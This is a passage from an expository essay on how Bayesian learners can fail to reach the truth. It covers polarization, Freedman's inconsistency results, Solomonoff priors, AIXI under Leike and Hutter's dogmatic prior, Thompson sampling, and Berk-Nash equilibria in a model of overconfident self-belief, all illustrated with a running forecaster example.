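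If her long-run record is 70%, the first colleague becomes almost certain that she is skilled. The second was expecting 71% or 29%, so he concludes that the record is uninformative and stays at 2/3. At 71%, the second becomes almost certain that she is skilled and the first keeps his original estimate. At 50%, neither changes his estimate. Whatever the percentage, their probabilities that she is skilled end up at least 1/3 apart. Before any results come in, each is nearly certain that he will learn the truth and that the other won't.

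The doubt in this example can be arbitrarily small. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that something similar can happen near every standard model, though only for some kinds of doubt. In one family of cases, disagreement lasts if people assign fairly high probabilities to frequencies far from the one they expect, but disappears if those probabilities fall off quickly, as in a bell curve. The two people may also nearly agree for a long time before their beliefs diverge.

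This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because the two colleagues come to agree on how often she will be right in future. They still disagree about why she will be right that often, and "I am skilled" is one explanation. A forecaster who blames her misses on a permanently faulty feed is in the same position, since she and her critics can predict the same future misses without ever agreeing about her ability.

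Asher and Hunter (2022), in *When learning becomes impossible*, describe another way to misread evidence, in which trust in a source and belief in its reports strengthen each other. In their example, a person is 60% confident in a hypothesis that favors a source. Successive reports from that source raise her confidence to about 86%, 96%, and then 99%, and she ends up discounting whatever contradicts it. They note that this can happen even if the source only repeats itself. But a careful Bayesian would count a repeated report once, so that version depends on mistakenly treating repeated reports as independent.

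### When there are too many hypotheses

If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, such as "right" and "wrong", and the prior doesn't exclude the true probabilities, the posterior converges to the truth. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) explains how this can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose the forecaster records how many forecasts she makes after each miss, up to and including the next one, a count that can be any positive whole number. She has no fixed theory of these counts, so she spreads her prior over every possible distribution of them. In 1963 David Freedman constructed a prior of this kind that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth but still leads to the wrong distribution. In his example the truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, which here means that she misses a quarter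 of her forecasts. Her posterior converges on parameter 3/4, so as she records more counts she becomes surer that she misses three-quarters of her forecasts.

The problem arises because two distributions are neighbors in Freedman's sense if they assign nearly the same probabilities to the first several whole numbers, even if they differ greatly on large ones. So the prior can favor hypotheses that are close to the truth in this sense but give long streaks far too little probability. Each long streak then counts heavily against those hypotheses, and a hypothesis that is wrong about the common cases can end up with more probability than they do.

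Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that any Bayesian's own prior makes her certain that her posterior will converge to the truth. Freedman later proved that for most combinations of a prior and a truth, in a topological sense of "most", the posterior does not converge to the truth. The two results are compatible because a set of possibilities can be large in the topological sense and still have probability zero.

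Diaconis and Freedman warn that with many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have." Because Bayesians tended to respond that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's, the two looked at a kind of prior that a practicing Bayesian had proposed for an ordinary task, finding the center of a set of noisy measurements. For some patterns of noise, the Bayesian estimate keeps swinging between two wrong values on either side of the center as measurements accumulate, while the plain average settles on the center.

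They also offer remedies. Some priors are consistent whatever the truth is, and for whole-number data such priors can be arbitrarily close to any other prior. A person can also test her prior on imaginary data. The forecaster could ask what she would believe after 50 straight misses. If she would still believe she is reliable, and finds this absurd, she can change her prior before the real results arrive.

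### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Bayesians who see the same evidence can also change their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he becomes less confident of that.

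The forecaster could do the same with a miss. Suppose a fault in the feed swaps wet and dry readings, so that a reliable forecaster who follows it is wrong 90% of the time and a mediocre one 60%. If she is sure the feed had this fault, a miss counts as evidence of skill and raises her confidence that she is reliable from 0.8 to 0.86. A colleague who is sure the feed was sound would lower their confidence in her from 0.5 to 0.2 after the same miss. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but checking the feed would show which of them started from a false assumption.

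Jern and colleagues prove when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. A third factor must affect the evidence other than through the hypothesis, as the fault in the feed does here. Without such a factor, people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis multiply their odds by the same number, so their beliefs move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues use this result to reinterpret a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies and both grew more confident. The participants' responses could be rational if, for example, they assumed that most researchers disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect, but this doesn't establish that the participants reasoned this way.

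Evidence can even make people disagree about something they had agreed on. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one person gives some claim a 10% chance of being true and another gives it 90%. They are about to toss a fair coin, and both give a 50% chance to a "match", meaning that the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and it lands tails. Once the coin lands heads, there is a match exactly when the claim is true, so the first person now gives a match a 10% chance and the second gives it 90%.

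An impossibility theorem seems to point the other way. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, reports that in 2013 Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proved that a shared signal can't push two Bayesians apart on a single ordered scale. On their definition, one person's whole distribution has to shift down and the other's, which was already higher, has to shift up. For a scale with finitely many points and a signal that both people read the same way, the reason is fairly simple:

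- For the low person to move down, the signal must be at least as probable at the bottom of the scale as she expected on average, and no more probable at the top than she expected.
- For the high person to move up, it must be no more probable at the bottom than he expected, and at least as probable at the top.

Together, these conditions make each quantity at least as large as the next, all the way around a circle, so the quantities must all be equal. The same argument applies to each subsequent point on the scale, so nobody moves.

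Danenberg shows that adding a second scale changes the result. Suppose two people disagree about economic policy and immigration policy, and the best policy on each issue could be liberal or conservative. One gives "liberal" a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the other gives it 3/8. Both then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative. The first person had given 3/8 to "both liberal" and 1/8 to "both conservative", so her probability for "liberal" rises to 3/4 on each issue. The other person's falls to 1/4. They now disagree more on both issues, and further evidence of the same kind won't bring them back together.

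Under a stricter definition of polarization, which also covers combinations of issues, rational people can move apart after one signal but not in the limit as evidence accumulates. Under the strictest definition Danenberg considers, they can't move apart at all. A claim that rational people never polarize is therefore unclear unless it specifies what has to move apart. The chess players fit this pattern because their second scale is who has the white pieces.

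### Are Bayesians bound to be overconfident?

By Doob's theorem, every Bayesian is certain of converging to the truth, and Gordon Belot calls this certainty arrogant. The philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar complaint in 1980. In a passage that Nielsen and Stewart quote, he wrote that the theorem doesn't establish that rational Bayesians will find the true hypothesis, "only ... that rational Bayesians are certain that he will".

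Belot's argument applies to any agent who stays open-minded about a suitable hypothesis. One example is a forecaster's hypothesis that "from some day on, I will never miss again". She is open-minded about it if, whatever her record so far, enough further correct forecasts would raise her confidence in it above 50% and enough further misses would lower it below 50%. A record can then be constructed to mislead her. She is right until her confidence passes 50%, then misses until it falls below 50%, and so on forever. She misses infinitely often, so the hypothesis is false, but her confidence in it keeps rising back above 50%.

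The agent's theory of rationality makes her assign probability zero to the set of all records on which her confidence keeps crossing 50% without end, so she is certain that she won't meet one. Yet any finite record could continue in this way, and Belot showed that such records are typical in the topological sense.

One reply is that topology is a bad guide to what an agent should expect. In 2018 a group that included the statistician Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out that Belot's standard itself demands extreme opinions. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the frequency of heads never settles down, yet few people would call it arrogant to expect that it will.

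Adam Elga replied that the charge of immodesty depends on countable additivity. Suppose the forecaster gives a 1/2 chance to "I will never miss" and 1/2 to "my first miss will come on some day, and no day is more likely than any other". Each day then has probability zero, although together the days have probability 1/2, which countable additivity forbids. After 1,000 right forecasts she still gives a 1/2 chance to never missing, because the days ruled out so far had probability zero. She knows from the start that if she never misses, she will stay at 1/2 forever, so she gives a 50% chance to never learning the truth. That makes her modest, but it also means that no run of successes can make her more confident.

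Diaconis and Freedman report that statisticians generally agree that someone who really has a precise prior should use it and ignore failures to which it gives probability zero. But Diaconis and Freedman add that people often have only a rough opinion and choose a precise prior for mathematical convenience. Belot's complaint applies more strongly to those people, since their certainty comes partly from details of the prior that they never believed.

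Certainty about reaching the truth also differs from certainty about reaching agreement. Nielsen and Stewart prove that under a condition weaker than absolute continuity, a Bayesian must be certain only that she and another person will either reach consensus or polarize. In some cases she must assign polarization a positive probability. This is a kind of modesty, but it doesn't answer Belot, because the Bayesian may still be certain that she will be the one who is right.

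### Expecting one's luck to turn

The agents so far treat a run of misses as a sign of more misses, unless they attribute the misses to something else. An agent with an anti-inductive prior thinks another miss is less likely after a run of them. Similarly, in the earlier urn with five red balls and five white, drawing a red first lowers the chance of a second red from 1/2 to 4/9.

This works because the urn runs out. Call a sequence exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many reds it contains and not on their order. The draws from the urn are exchangeable, but they stop after ten. For an infinite exchangeable sequence, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti applies. The sequence behaves as if someone had picked a bias p at random and then tossed a coin with that bias forever. Write 1 for red and 0 for white. The covariance of the first two draws is then:

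E[p²] − (E[p])²

This is the variance of p, which can't be negative. So in an infinite exchangeable sequence, seeing a red can never make the next red less likely. If the bias is known for certain, the chance stays the same.

Draws in a long finite exchangeable sequence can be only slightly negatively correlated. With N draws, the correlation between any two can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). The urn's ten draws have a correlation of −1/9, the lowest possible. If the forecaster thinks of her next 1,000 forecasts as exchangeable and gives each a 1/2 chance of being a miss, one miss can lower the chance of another only to 49.95%. To expect a larger drop, she has to believe that the order of her results matters.

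She can do this without violating the laws of probability. Suppose she reverses the usual rule of learning from frequencies, so that after n straight misses she gives the next miss a probability of only 1/(n + 2). After ten misses, she is 92% sure of being right tomorrow. In advance, she gave ten straight misses a probability of 1 in 39,916,800, but the surprise gives her no reason to change her rule, because under her prior each miss makes success more likely the next time.

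In his essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines creatures that always treat past failure as a reason to expect success. Asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before, which is consistent with their own standard. Yudkowsky argues that people who defend ordinary induction by its past success also reason in a circle, so no argument that assumes neither standard will persuade the creatures.

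Evidence can correct a forecaster who grows more confident of a hit after each miss, unless she gives ordinary induction zero probability. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-million chance to Laplace's rule, under which the probability of another miss after n straight misses is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the rest to the reverse rule, under which it is 1/(n + 2). Ten straight misses have a probability of 1/11 under Laplace's rule and about 1 in 40 million under the reverse rule. After seeing them, she should think it about 78% likely that Laplace's rule is right.

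### Hypotheses that fit everything so far

A forecaster can also keep a good opinion of her future by saying after each miss that it was her last. The hypothesis "I will miss exactly ten times and then always be right" fits a record of ten misses perfectly, and so does the same hypothesis with eleven or a million in place of ten. As long as two such hypotheses make the same predictions, evidence can't change the odds between them, so the odds stay where the prior set them.

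Suppose an agent who makes one prediction a day gives "I will miss N times and then always be right" a probability of (1/2)ᴺ, for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. After each miss, she still gives a 1/2 chance to being right from tomorrow on. Each miss after the first refutes one hypothesis and leaves infinitely many like it. If she always misses, she will never learn this, because she gave it probability zero.

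If she puts 1% on "I will always miss" and scales her other hypotheses down to a total of 99%, then after eight straight misses the remaining hypotheses of improvement have a combined prior of only 0.77%, so permanent failure is more likely than not. After fifteen misses, she is 99.4% sure of it. Future dates of improvement still fit her record, but together they have too little probability left to outweigh permanent failure.

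Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, developed in the 1960s, gives some weight to every pattern that a computer can generate. A program of length L bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ on a chosen universal computer, which can run any program. If the shortest program that prints the forecaster's whole record, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, is K bits long, then the prior gives every stretch of the record a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the prior gives the true next result a chance of 1/2 or less, the probability of the record so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times. For results that involve chance but whose probabilities follow a computable rule, Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of the squared errors in the forecasts is at most (K ln 2)/2, where K is now the length of the shortest program for the rule.

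So an agent with this prior can't be a counter-inductivist forever. It also gives less weight to most sudden changes in a pattern, because a program that switches on a certain day needs extra bits to specify the day. But day 10¹⁰⁰ takes far fewer bits to describe than most days before it, so a switch on that day gets much more weight than you would expect from how far away it is.

The weak point is K, which depends on the choice of computer. Moving to a different universal computer changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, and this constant doesn't depend on the record. But nothing limits how big the constant can be. Someone could design a universal computer on which "I am about to improve" takes a few bits to write and every program without that prediction starts with a million bits of padding. An agent that used it would still satisfy Solomonoff's theorem, with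 a bound of more than a million errors, and a human forecaster who works every day for 50 years makes fewer than 20,000 forecasts. (No real agent could use the universal prior exactly, because no program can compute it.)

The bound also assumes that the next result arrives whatever the agent does. But an agent can act in ways that avoid the observations that would correct it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior keeps an agent on a fixed policy in this way, without ruling out any computable environment.

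## How can an agent's own choices keep a belief from being tested?

Suppose the forecaster is convinced that she would be hopeless without her data feed. She uses the feed every day, so however long her record gets, it never includes forecasts made without the feed, which could change her mind. She can keep the belief this way without misreading any evidence or making excuses.

To study this, we need a theory of agents that act. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a very general one, centered on an idealized agent named AIXI.

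### An agent that considers every computable world

At each step, AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 from its environment. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over all computable ones (roughly, those that a computer program could simulate). Like Solomonoff's universal prior, this prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The weighted average of all these environments, called a mixture and written ξ, gives the agent's overall prediction of what would follow from any course of action.

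A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Its value is the average reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less, so values also lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under ξ. No program can compute exactly what AIXI would do, so researchers use it as a theoretical standard rather than a design.

AIXI's prior gives some weight to the true environment if that environment is computable, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the theorem to show that the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. This holds only for the policy the agent follows. If another policy would yield more reward but the agent expects it to yield less, the agent may never try it and so never discover the mistake.

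### Building the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad prior can keep AIXI on any computable policy π, such as "always use the feed" or even "do nothing". Under the prior they construct, AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε reward, where ε can be set as small as one likes.

They first define a punishing environment, ν. While the agent does what π prescribes, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the first action that departs from π, ν pays 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then mix ν with the original mixture:

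ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The two weights add up to less than 1, which this theory allows. Scaled up to add to 1, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If ε is 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.91 and ξ has 0.09.

As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 1 however long it does so. The agent may still learn a great deal. Within ξ, weight shifts toward the environments that predict well, and ν's predictions improve equally because they copy those of ξ. Only the agent's beliefs about what would happen if it deviated from π stay as the prior set them.

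It remains to compare the agent's options. If following π has value V under ξ, it also has value V under ν. Deviating is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ:

- Following π: 0.909 × V + 0.091 × V = V
- Deviating: at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091

So the agent follows π whenever it expects π to yield more than 0.1. The same argument works for any ε, because deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

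Suppose the forecaster reasons this way and earns 1 for each correct forecast and 0 for each miss. With the feed, she is right 60% of the time. Apart from her fear of hell, she is sure she would be right 90% of the time if she ignored the feed and looked at the sky. Using the feed is worth 0.6 to her, and looking at the sky is worth 0.091 × 0.9, or about 0.08. So she keeps using the feed, and her results keep confirming that she is right 60% of the time with it.

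### What the agent protects

The agent protects the belief "if I act out of character, I will be ruined". It gives this belief a probability of 0.91, so the belief isn't dogmatic, despite the prior's name. The prior rules out no computable environment, because each one keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its original weight.

The difference would show if the agent ever deviated by accident or because somebody forced it to. A single reward above zero would rule out ν, and the agent would carry on with ξ alone. An agent that gave ν probability 1 could not correct itself this way. Neither agent ever deviates by choice, so someone who only watches them can't tell them apart.

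Strictly speaking, this is a belief about how the world would respond to the agent, though it can amount to a belief about the agent's own ability, as with "I would be hopeless without the feed". The mechanism works best for low opinions of abilities that the agent never uses. The forecaster tests "I am reliable" with every forecast, so to protect that belief by her choices she would have to avoid forecasting, or at least avoid the hard cases.

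### How contrived is it?

The agent stops following π if the reward it expects from π becomes low enough, since it then has little to lose. In the example, the forecaster would give up on the feed once she expected it to make her right less than about 8% of the time. A smaller ε lowers this threshold. With ε at 0.001, the agent stays with any policy from which it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, a small enough ε means it never stops following π.

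The prior is also contrived, because somebody has to choose π and write it in. Leike and Hutter themselves say that such priors should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a good rule for excluding them. A forecaster who just watches will predict much worse only if the universal computer behind her prior is as absurd as the one with a million bits of padding. The dogmatic prior requires a far less extreme computer. By Leike and Hutter's figures, an ordinary program needs only about four extra bits to run on it when ε is 0.1. Under Solomonoff's bound, four extra bits add about four bad guesses for a passive forecaster, but they can determine everything an acting agent ever does.

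According to Leike, a suitably skewed prior can trap not only AIXI but any Bayesian agent that considers environments where some mistakes are permanent. One exception is an agent that considers only a certain class of simple environments in which it can always get back to where it was, and that looks further ahead as time goes on. Such an agent learns to act optimally whatever its prior, because the time lost to a mistake becomes a smaller and smaller share of the future it cares about.

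### Optimal by whose prior?

In a 2005 book, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Ten years later, he coauthored the paper that undermined the main results behind this expectation.

One of those results was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including "do nothing", is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Their proof compares a policy with any supposedly better rival and finds a point where the two choose different actions. Some computable environment leads to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's action and 0 forever after any other. Every such rival therefore does worse than the policy in some environment, which makes the policy Pareto optimal.

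Another result was that AIXI gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg. The measure averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. The result holds only if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses an ordinary universal prior. If the measure instead uses a suitable dogmatic prior, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

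A dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail at very simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third digit right. Since π earns 1/3 on average, a dogmatic prior with a small enough ε can keep AIXI following π, and AIXI then does worse than random guessing, which earns 1/2 on average.

### Deciding that things are good enough

Ordinary priors can cause trouble too. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau had already proved, in work published in 2010 and 2013, that for every prior there is a computable environment in which a Bayes-optimal agent never learns to act optimally.

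Leike's version of the proof uses an agent with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other starts a long stretch of steps that give no reward, after which the agent is back where it began. The stretches get longer over time, so the agent loses nearly all the reward it cares about with each new attempt. An agent that knows this will eventually stop exploring for good.

Now take a second environment that is identical until the agent has stopped exploring, after which the unused action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees nothing different, continues to collect 1/2, and misses out on the other half at every step from then on. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". (In economic models of learning, too, agents with a correct model can stop experimenting too soon.)

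Unlike the agent that fears hell, this one has a reasonable opinion of its own strategy, based on plenty of experience, but that opinion goes out of date. Leike and Hutter trace both problems to discounting. An agent that cares less about later rewards can't justify exploring for long, so it has to rely on its prior, and it explores too little to correct any bias in that prior.

### Making the agent look

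One remedy is the knowledge-seeking agent, designed by Orseau and others, which ignores reward and chooses whatever it expects to teach it most about which environment it is in. In the example with ε = 0.1, the agent's uncertainty between ν and ξ is about 0.44 bits. Following π can never reduce this uncertainty, but one deviation could remove it, so a knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to deviate. These agents learn the value of both the actions they take and those they don't. Orseau's first design sought observations that were hard to predict, so noise distracted it in environments that involved chance. A later design fixed this by measuring how much the agent's beliefs about the environment should change.

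Knowledge-seeking agents don't pursue reward, so in 2013 Tor Lattimore combined one with AIXI to make an agent called BayesExp. It checks how much it could expect to learn by exploring. If the amount is above a threshold, which falls over time, it explores for long enough to cover most of the reward it cares about, because a reward may come only after a long series of unrewarding steps. Otherwise it takes one step toward reward and checks again. Lattimore proved that BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero, provided that the distance it looks ahead grows more slowly than the time it has been running.

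Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores without measuring information. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a long stretch as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment that its prior doesn't rule out, but gives no rate of convergence.

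Thompson sampling defeats the dogmatic prior of the forecaster with a 91% fear of hell. When she weighs all the possibilities together, the fear always determines her choice. With Thompson sampling, each draw has about a 9% chance of picking another possibility, and she then spends a whole stretch looking at the sky. The chance that she still hasn't done so after 50 draws is under 1%. Her fear ends the first time she forecasts correctly without the feed.

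In Leike's informal explanation of the theorem, an agent that draws an overly optimistic environment acts on it, gets less reward than expected and learns from the result. But if the environment it draws is too pessimistic, the agent may avoid exactly the actions that would prove it wrong. To correct that error, it needs another draw that leads it to do something that brings more reward than the pessimistic environment allowed.

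### The price of finding out

Exploration can be a waste. In an example adapted from Leike, a machine has 101 levers. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The agent doesn't know which of the others pays 1. Over 100 pulls, a Bayesian who sticks to the first lever earns 1 less than someone who knew the best lever. An agent using Thompson sampling tries the unknown levers one after another and earns about 50 less.

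An agent's belief that an action would ruin it can be true. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No policy does well both in this environment and in the one where the two actions are swapped. An agent that tests every belief that an action would ruin it will eventually test one that is true. Leike states the dilemma in a formulation that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

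The guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling allow this because they only require the agent to do as well as it can from its current position. In a trap every action is equally bad, so any action is optimal. Leike and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The total reward it loses, compared with following the best policy from the start, then grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step approaches zero. But an agent with a dogmatic prior is unsure whether its mistakes are recoverable, and it can't find out without risking one that isn't.

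### When everyone's beliefs fit what they see

In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described a similar situation in games, which they called self-confirming equilibrium. Each player acts best given beliefs that are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. A shopkeeper might never cut prices for fear that a rival would start a price war. The rival would in fact do nothing, but since prices never fall, neither of them finds out. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, by contrast, beliefs can be wrong even about what the agent sees, as long as they fit those observations as well as the agent's model allows. Self-confirming equilibrium also differs from the dogmatic prior, which specifies where the false belief came from and is an example of such a belief surviving Bayesian learning even though the prior excludes no computable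 environment.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a closely related idea, subjective equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a new kind of universal agent. Unlike AIXI, which treats itself as separate from the world it predicts, an embedded agent considers whole universes that include itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It is therefore uncertain about its own policy, and each action it takes is evidence about that policy and everything connected with it. This can help an agent playing against its own copy, because it can infer that if it cooperates, the copy probably will too.

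The same kind of inference can support a dogmatic belief. AIXI stays on π because it expects a deviation to cause its ruin. An embedded agent may stay on π because it would take a deviation as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards, even if the deviation caused nothing. The forecaster would be reasoning like this if she thought, "Only a forecaster in serious trouble would ignore the feed, so if I ignore it, I must be in serious trouble." This is a belief about herself in the full sense, and she never ignores the feed, so she never sees what she would take as evidence that she is in trouble.

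Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies an equilibrium. Each agent then does what seems best to it and sees nothing that contradicts its beliefs. So we can infer almost nothing about how well such agents are doing from the fact that they have reached an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer had shown that false beliefs about untried moves do less harm in simpler repeated games, where players see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. Whatever the players end up doing in those games could also happen in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where they have correct beliefs about one another. That guarantee does not hold when agents must learn the payoffs of their actions from experience.

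Meulemans and colleagues suggest that embedded agents could be even more prone to dogmatic beliefs than AIXI. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since it applies equally to agents that treat themselves as separate from the world. They propose adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents as future work. Random choice might have an extra benefit for such agents, because an agent that knows it deviated because of a random draw has less reason to treat the deviation as evidence of what kind of agent it is.

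## What does an agent get wrong when it is certain of its own ability?

An agent with the dogmatic prior never tries the actions that would prove it wrong. A forecaster who overrates her own skill can't avoid contrary evidence this way, because her skill affects every result she gets. If she is certain of her skill anyway, she has to change some other belief to account for disappointing results, and that belief then guides what she does next.

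*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) works out what happens when an agent holds a dogmatic belief about itself, giving probability 1 to an inflated figure for its ability. The agent's results depend on its ability, its action, luck, and an outside condition it doesn't know, such as how good its colleagues are or how much difference effort makes. It learns about that condition by Bayes' rule, and in each period it picks the action that looks best for that period.

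The three economists fix the belief about ability for two reasons. It keeps the mathematics manageable, and many psychologists think people are extremely reluctant to lower their opinion of themselves. They also study a less rigid agent, which is unsure of its ability but always sees its contribution as somewhat larger than it was. In the case they analyze, that agent ends up with the same false belief about the outside condition.

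### A worked example

The numbers in this example don't come from the paper. Suppose the forecaster starts selling her forecasts. Her weekly income, apart from luck, is 2 + 2x, where x is the effort she puts into finding clients. Her skill brings in the first 2 without any effort, and each unit of effort adds another 2. Effort costs her x²/2. If she believes the return to each unit of effort is b, her best choice is x = b. The true return is 2, so she should choose x = 2, which leaves her with 2 + 4 − 2 = 4.

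She is certain that her skill brings in 2.75. She starts with the correct belief that the return to effort is 2, and works at that level long enough for good and bad luck to cancel out. She expects 6.75 and gets 6. Since she can't doubt her skill, she works out which return would explain an income of 6:

2.75 + 2b = 6, so b = 1.625

She lowers her estimate of how much finding clients pays, so she puts less effort into it. Her income falls by more than she expected, because the true return is still 2, and she again has a disappointing result to explain.

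| Effort | Income she expects | Income she gets | New estimate of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.75 | 6 | 1.63 |
| 1.63 | 5.39 | 5.25 | 1.54 |
| 1.54 | 5.12 | 5.08 | 1.51 |
| 1.5 (in the end) | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |

After paying for her effort, she ends up with 3.875 instead of 4.

If she had been unable to change her effort, her estimate would have stopped at 1.63, which is wrong, but she would still have earned 4. Because she can act on what she learns, her error is a third larger (0.5 instead of 0.375) and she earns less. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating. They prove that it occurs whenever the best action rises with the outside condition and doesn't rise with ability, provided the agent's initial action isn't too far from the best one.

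In the table she uses only her latest results. A Bayesian would use all of them and revise her estimate more slowly, but Heidhues and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, the agent's beliefs still converge to the resting point with probability 1. Their proof assumes there is only one resting point. This example has a second, at an estimated return of 0.5, but an estimate that starts near 0.5 moves away from it.

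### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The bottom row of the table is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept that the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. It has two requirements:

- The agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs. If the return were 1.5, an effort of 1.5 would be best.
- Among the beliefs that the agent's model allows, it holds those that best fit the results of that action. At an effort of 1.5, the forecaster expects 2.75 + 1.5 × 1.5 = 5, and she gets 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5.

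As in Berk's theorem, the best fit is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth. But here the forecaster's beliefs affect her effort, and her effort affects which data her beliefs have to fit.

On average, the agent's results no longer surprise it, because its beliefs happen to fit them exactly. The outcome is therefore also a self-confirming equilibrium. Heidhues and colleagues show that if the agent compared the luck it thinks it has had with the luck it should expect, it would find nothing wrong, even with unlimited data.

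She would notice something odd only if she went back to an effort of 2, where she would expect 5.75 and get 6. Even then she would conclude that the return was 1.63 after all, because her belief about her skill is the only belief she can't revise.

### How bad can it get?

The forecaster loses only about 3% of her income, but such a loss can be far larger than the original error. Heidhues and colleagues use the example of a policymaker whose results depend on ability, on conditions in the country, and on how closely the policy matches those conditions. Suppose the policymaker's true ability and the true conditions are both 0, the policymaker overrates their ability by 1, and each point of mismatch between policy and conditions lowers the result by 0.9.

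If the policy were fixed at the correct level, the policymaker would come to believe conditions were at about −0.53. When they can adjust the policy, they end up believing conditions are at −10. They set the policy to match that belief and lose 9 points because it doesn't fit the actual conditions. They expected exactly this result, since an ability of 1 in conditions of −10 gives −9.

If they lost 0.5 points for each point of mismatch instead, they would settle at −2 and lose only 1 point. Higher stakes therefore make the final belief worse, and Heidhues and colleagues prove this more generally. The agent's own mistakes do more damage when the stakes are higher, so it needs a bleaker view of the world to account for that damage.

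Underconfidence is much less harmful. A policymaker who underrates their ability by 1, again with a loss of 0.9 per point, gets better results than expected and decides that conditions must be good. They adjust the policy to match, and the worse results that follow pull their estimate of conditions back toward the truth. The estimate settles about 0.53 too high, and they lose less than half a point. In this kind of example, an underconfident agent never loses more than the amount by which it underrates itself, but an overconfident agent's losses have no such limit.

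The forecaster's case has the same asymmetry. If she were certain that her skill brought in 1.25, she would first estimate the return at 2.38. She would then work harder, and her estimate would settle at 2.32, so in this case the feedback would reduce her error.

Heidhues and colleagues point to vicious circles that management researchers and sociologists have described. A manager disappointed with an employee adds supervision and assigns duller work, the employee loses motivation, and the manager sees this as proof that the supervision was needed. These parallels are informal, though, because nobody measured the managers' beliefs about themselves.

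Overconfidence does no lasting harm if ability and the outside condition affect results only through a combined quantity. For example, if a team's output depends on effort and the team's total ability, a member who overrates herself will underrate her colleagues just enough to get the total right, so she will choose the right effort.

### A test with a harsh marker

Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020) tested the theory in an online experiment, reported in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* They recruited 226 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 189 after attention checks. The participants took five verbal reasoning tests of eight questions each. A computer gave them credit for only half of their correct answers. They knew that it rejected a fixed share of correct answers, but not how large that share was, and they saw only their final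 mark. A low mark could therefore mean that they had done badly or that the marking was harsh.

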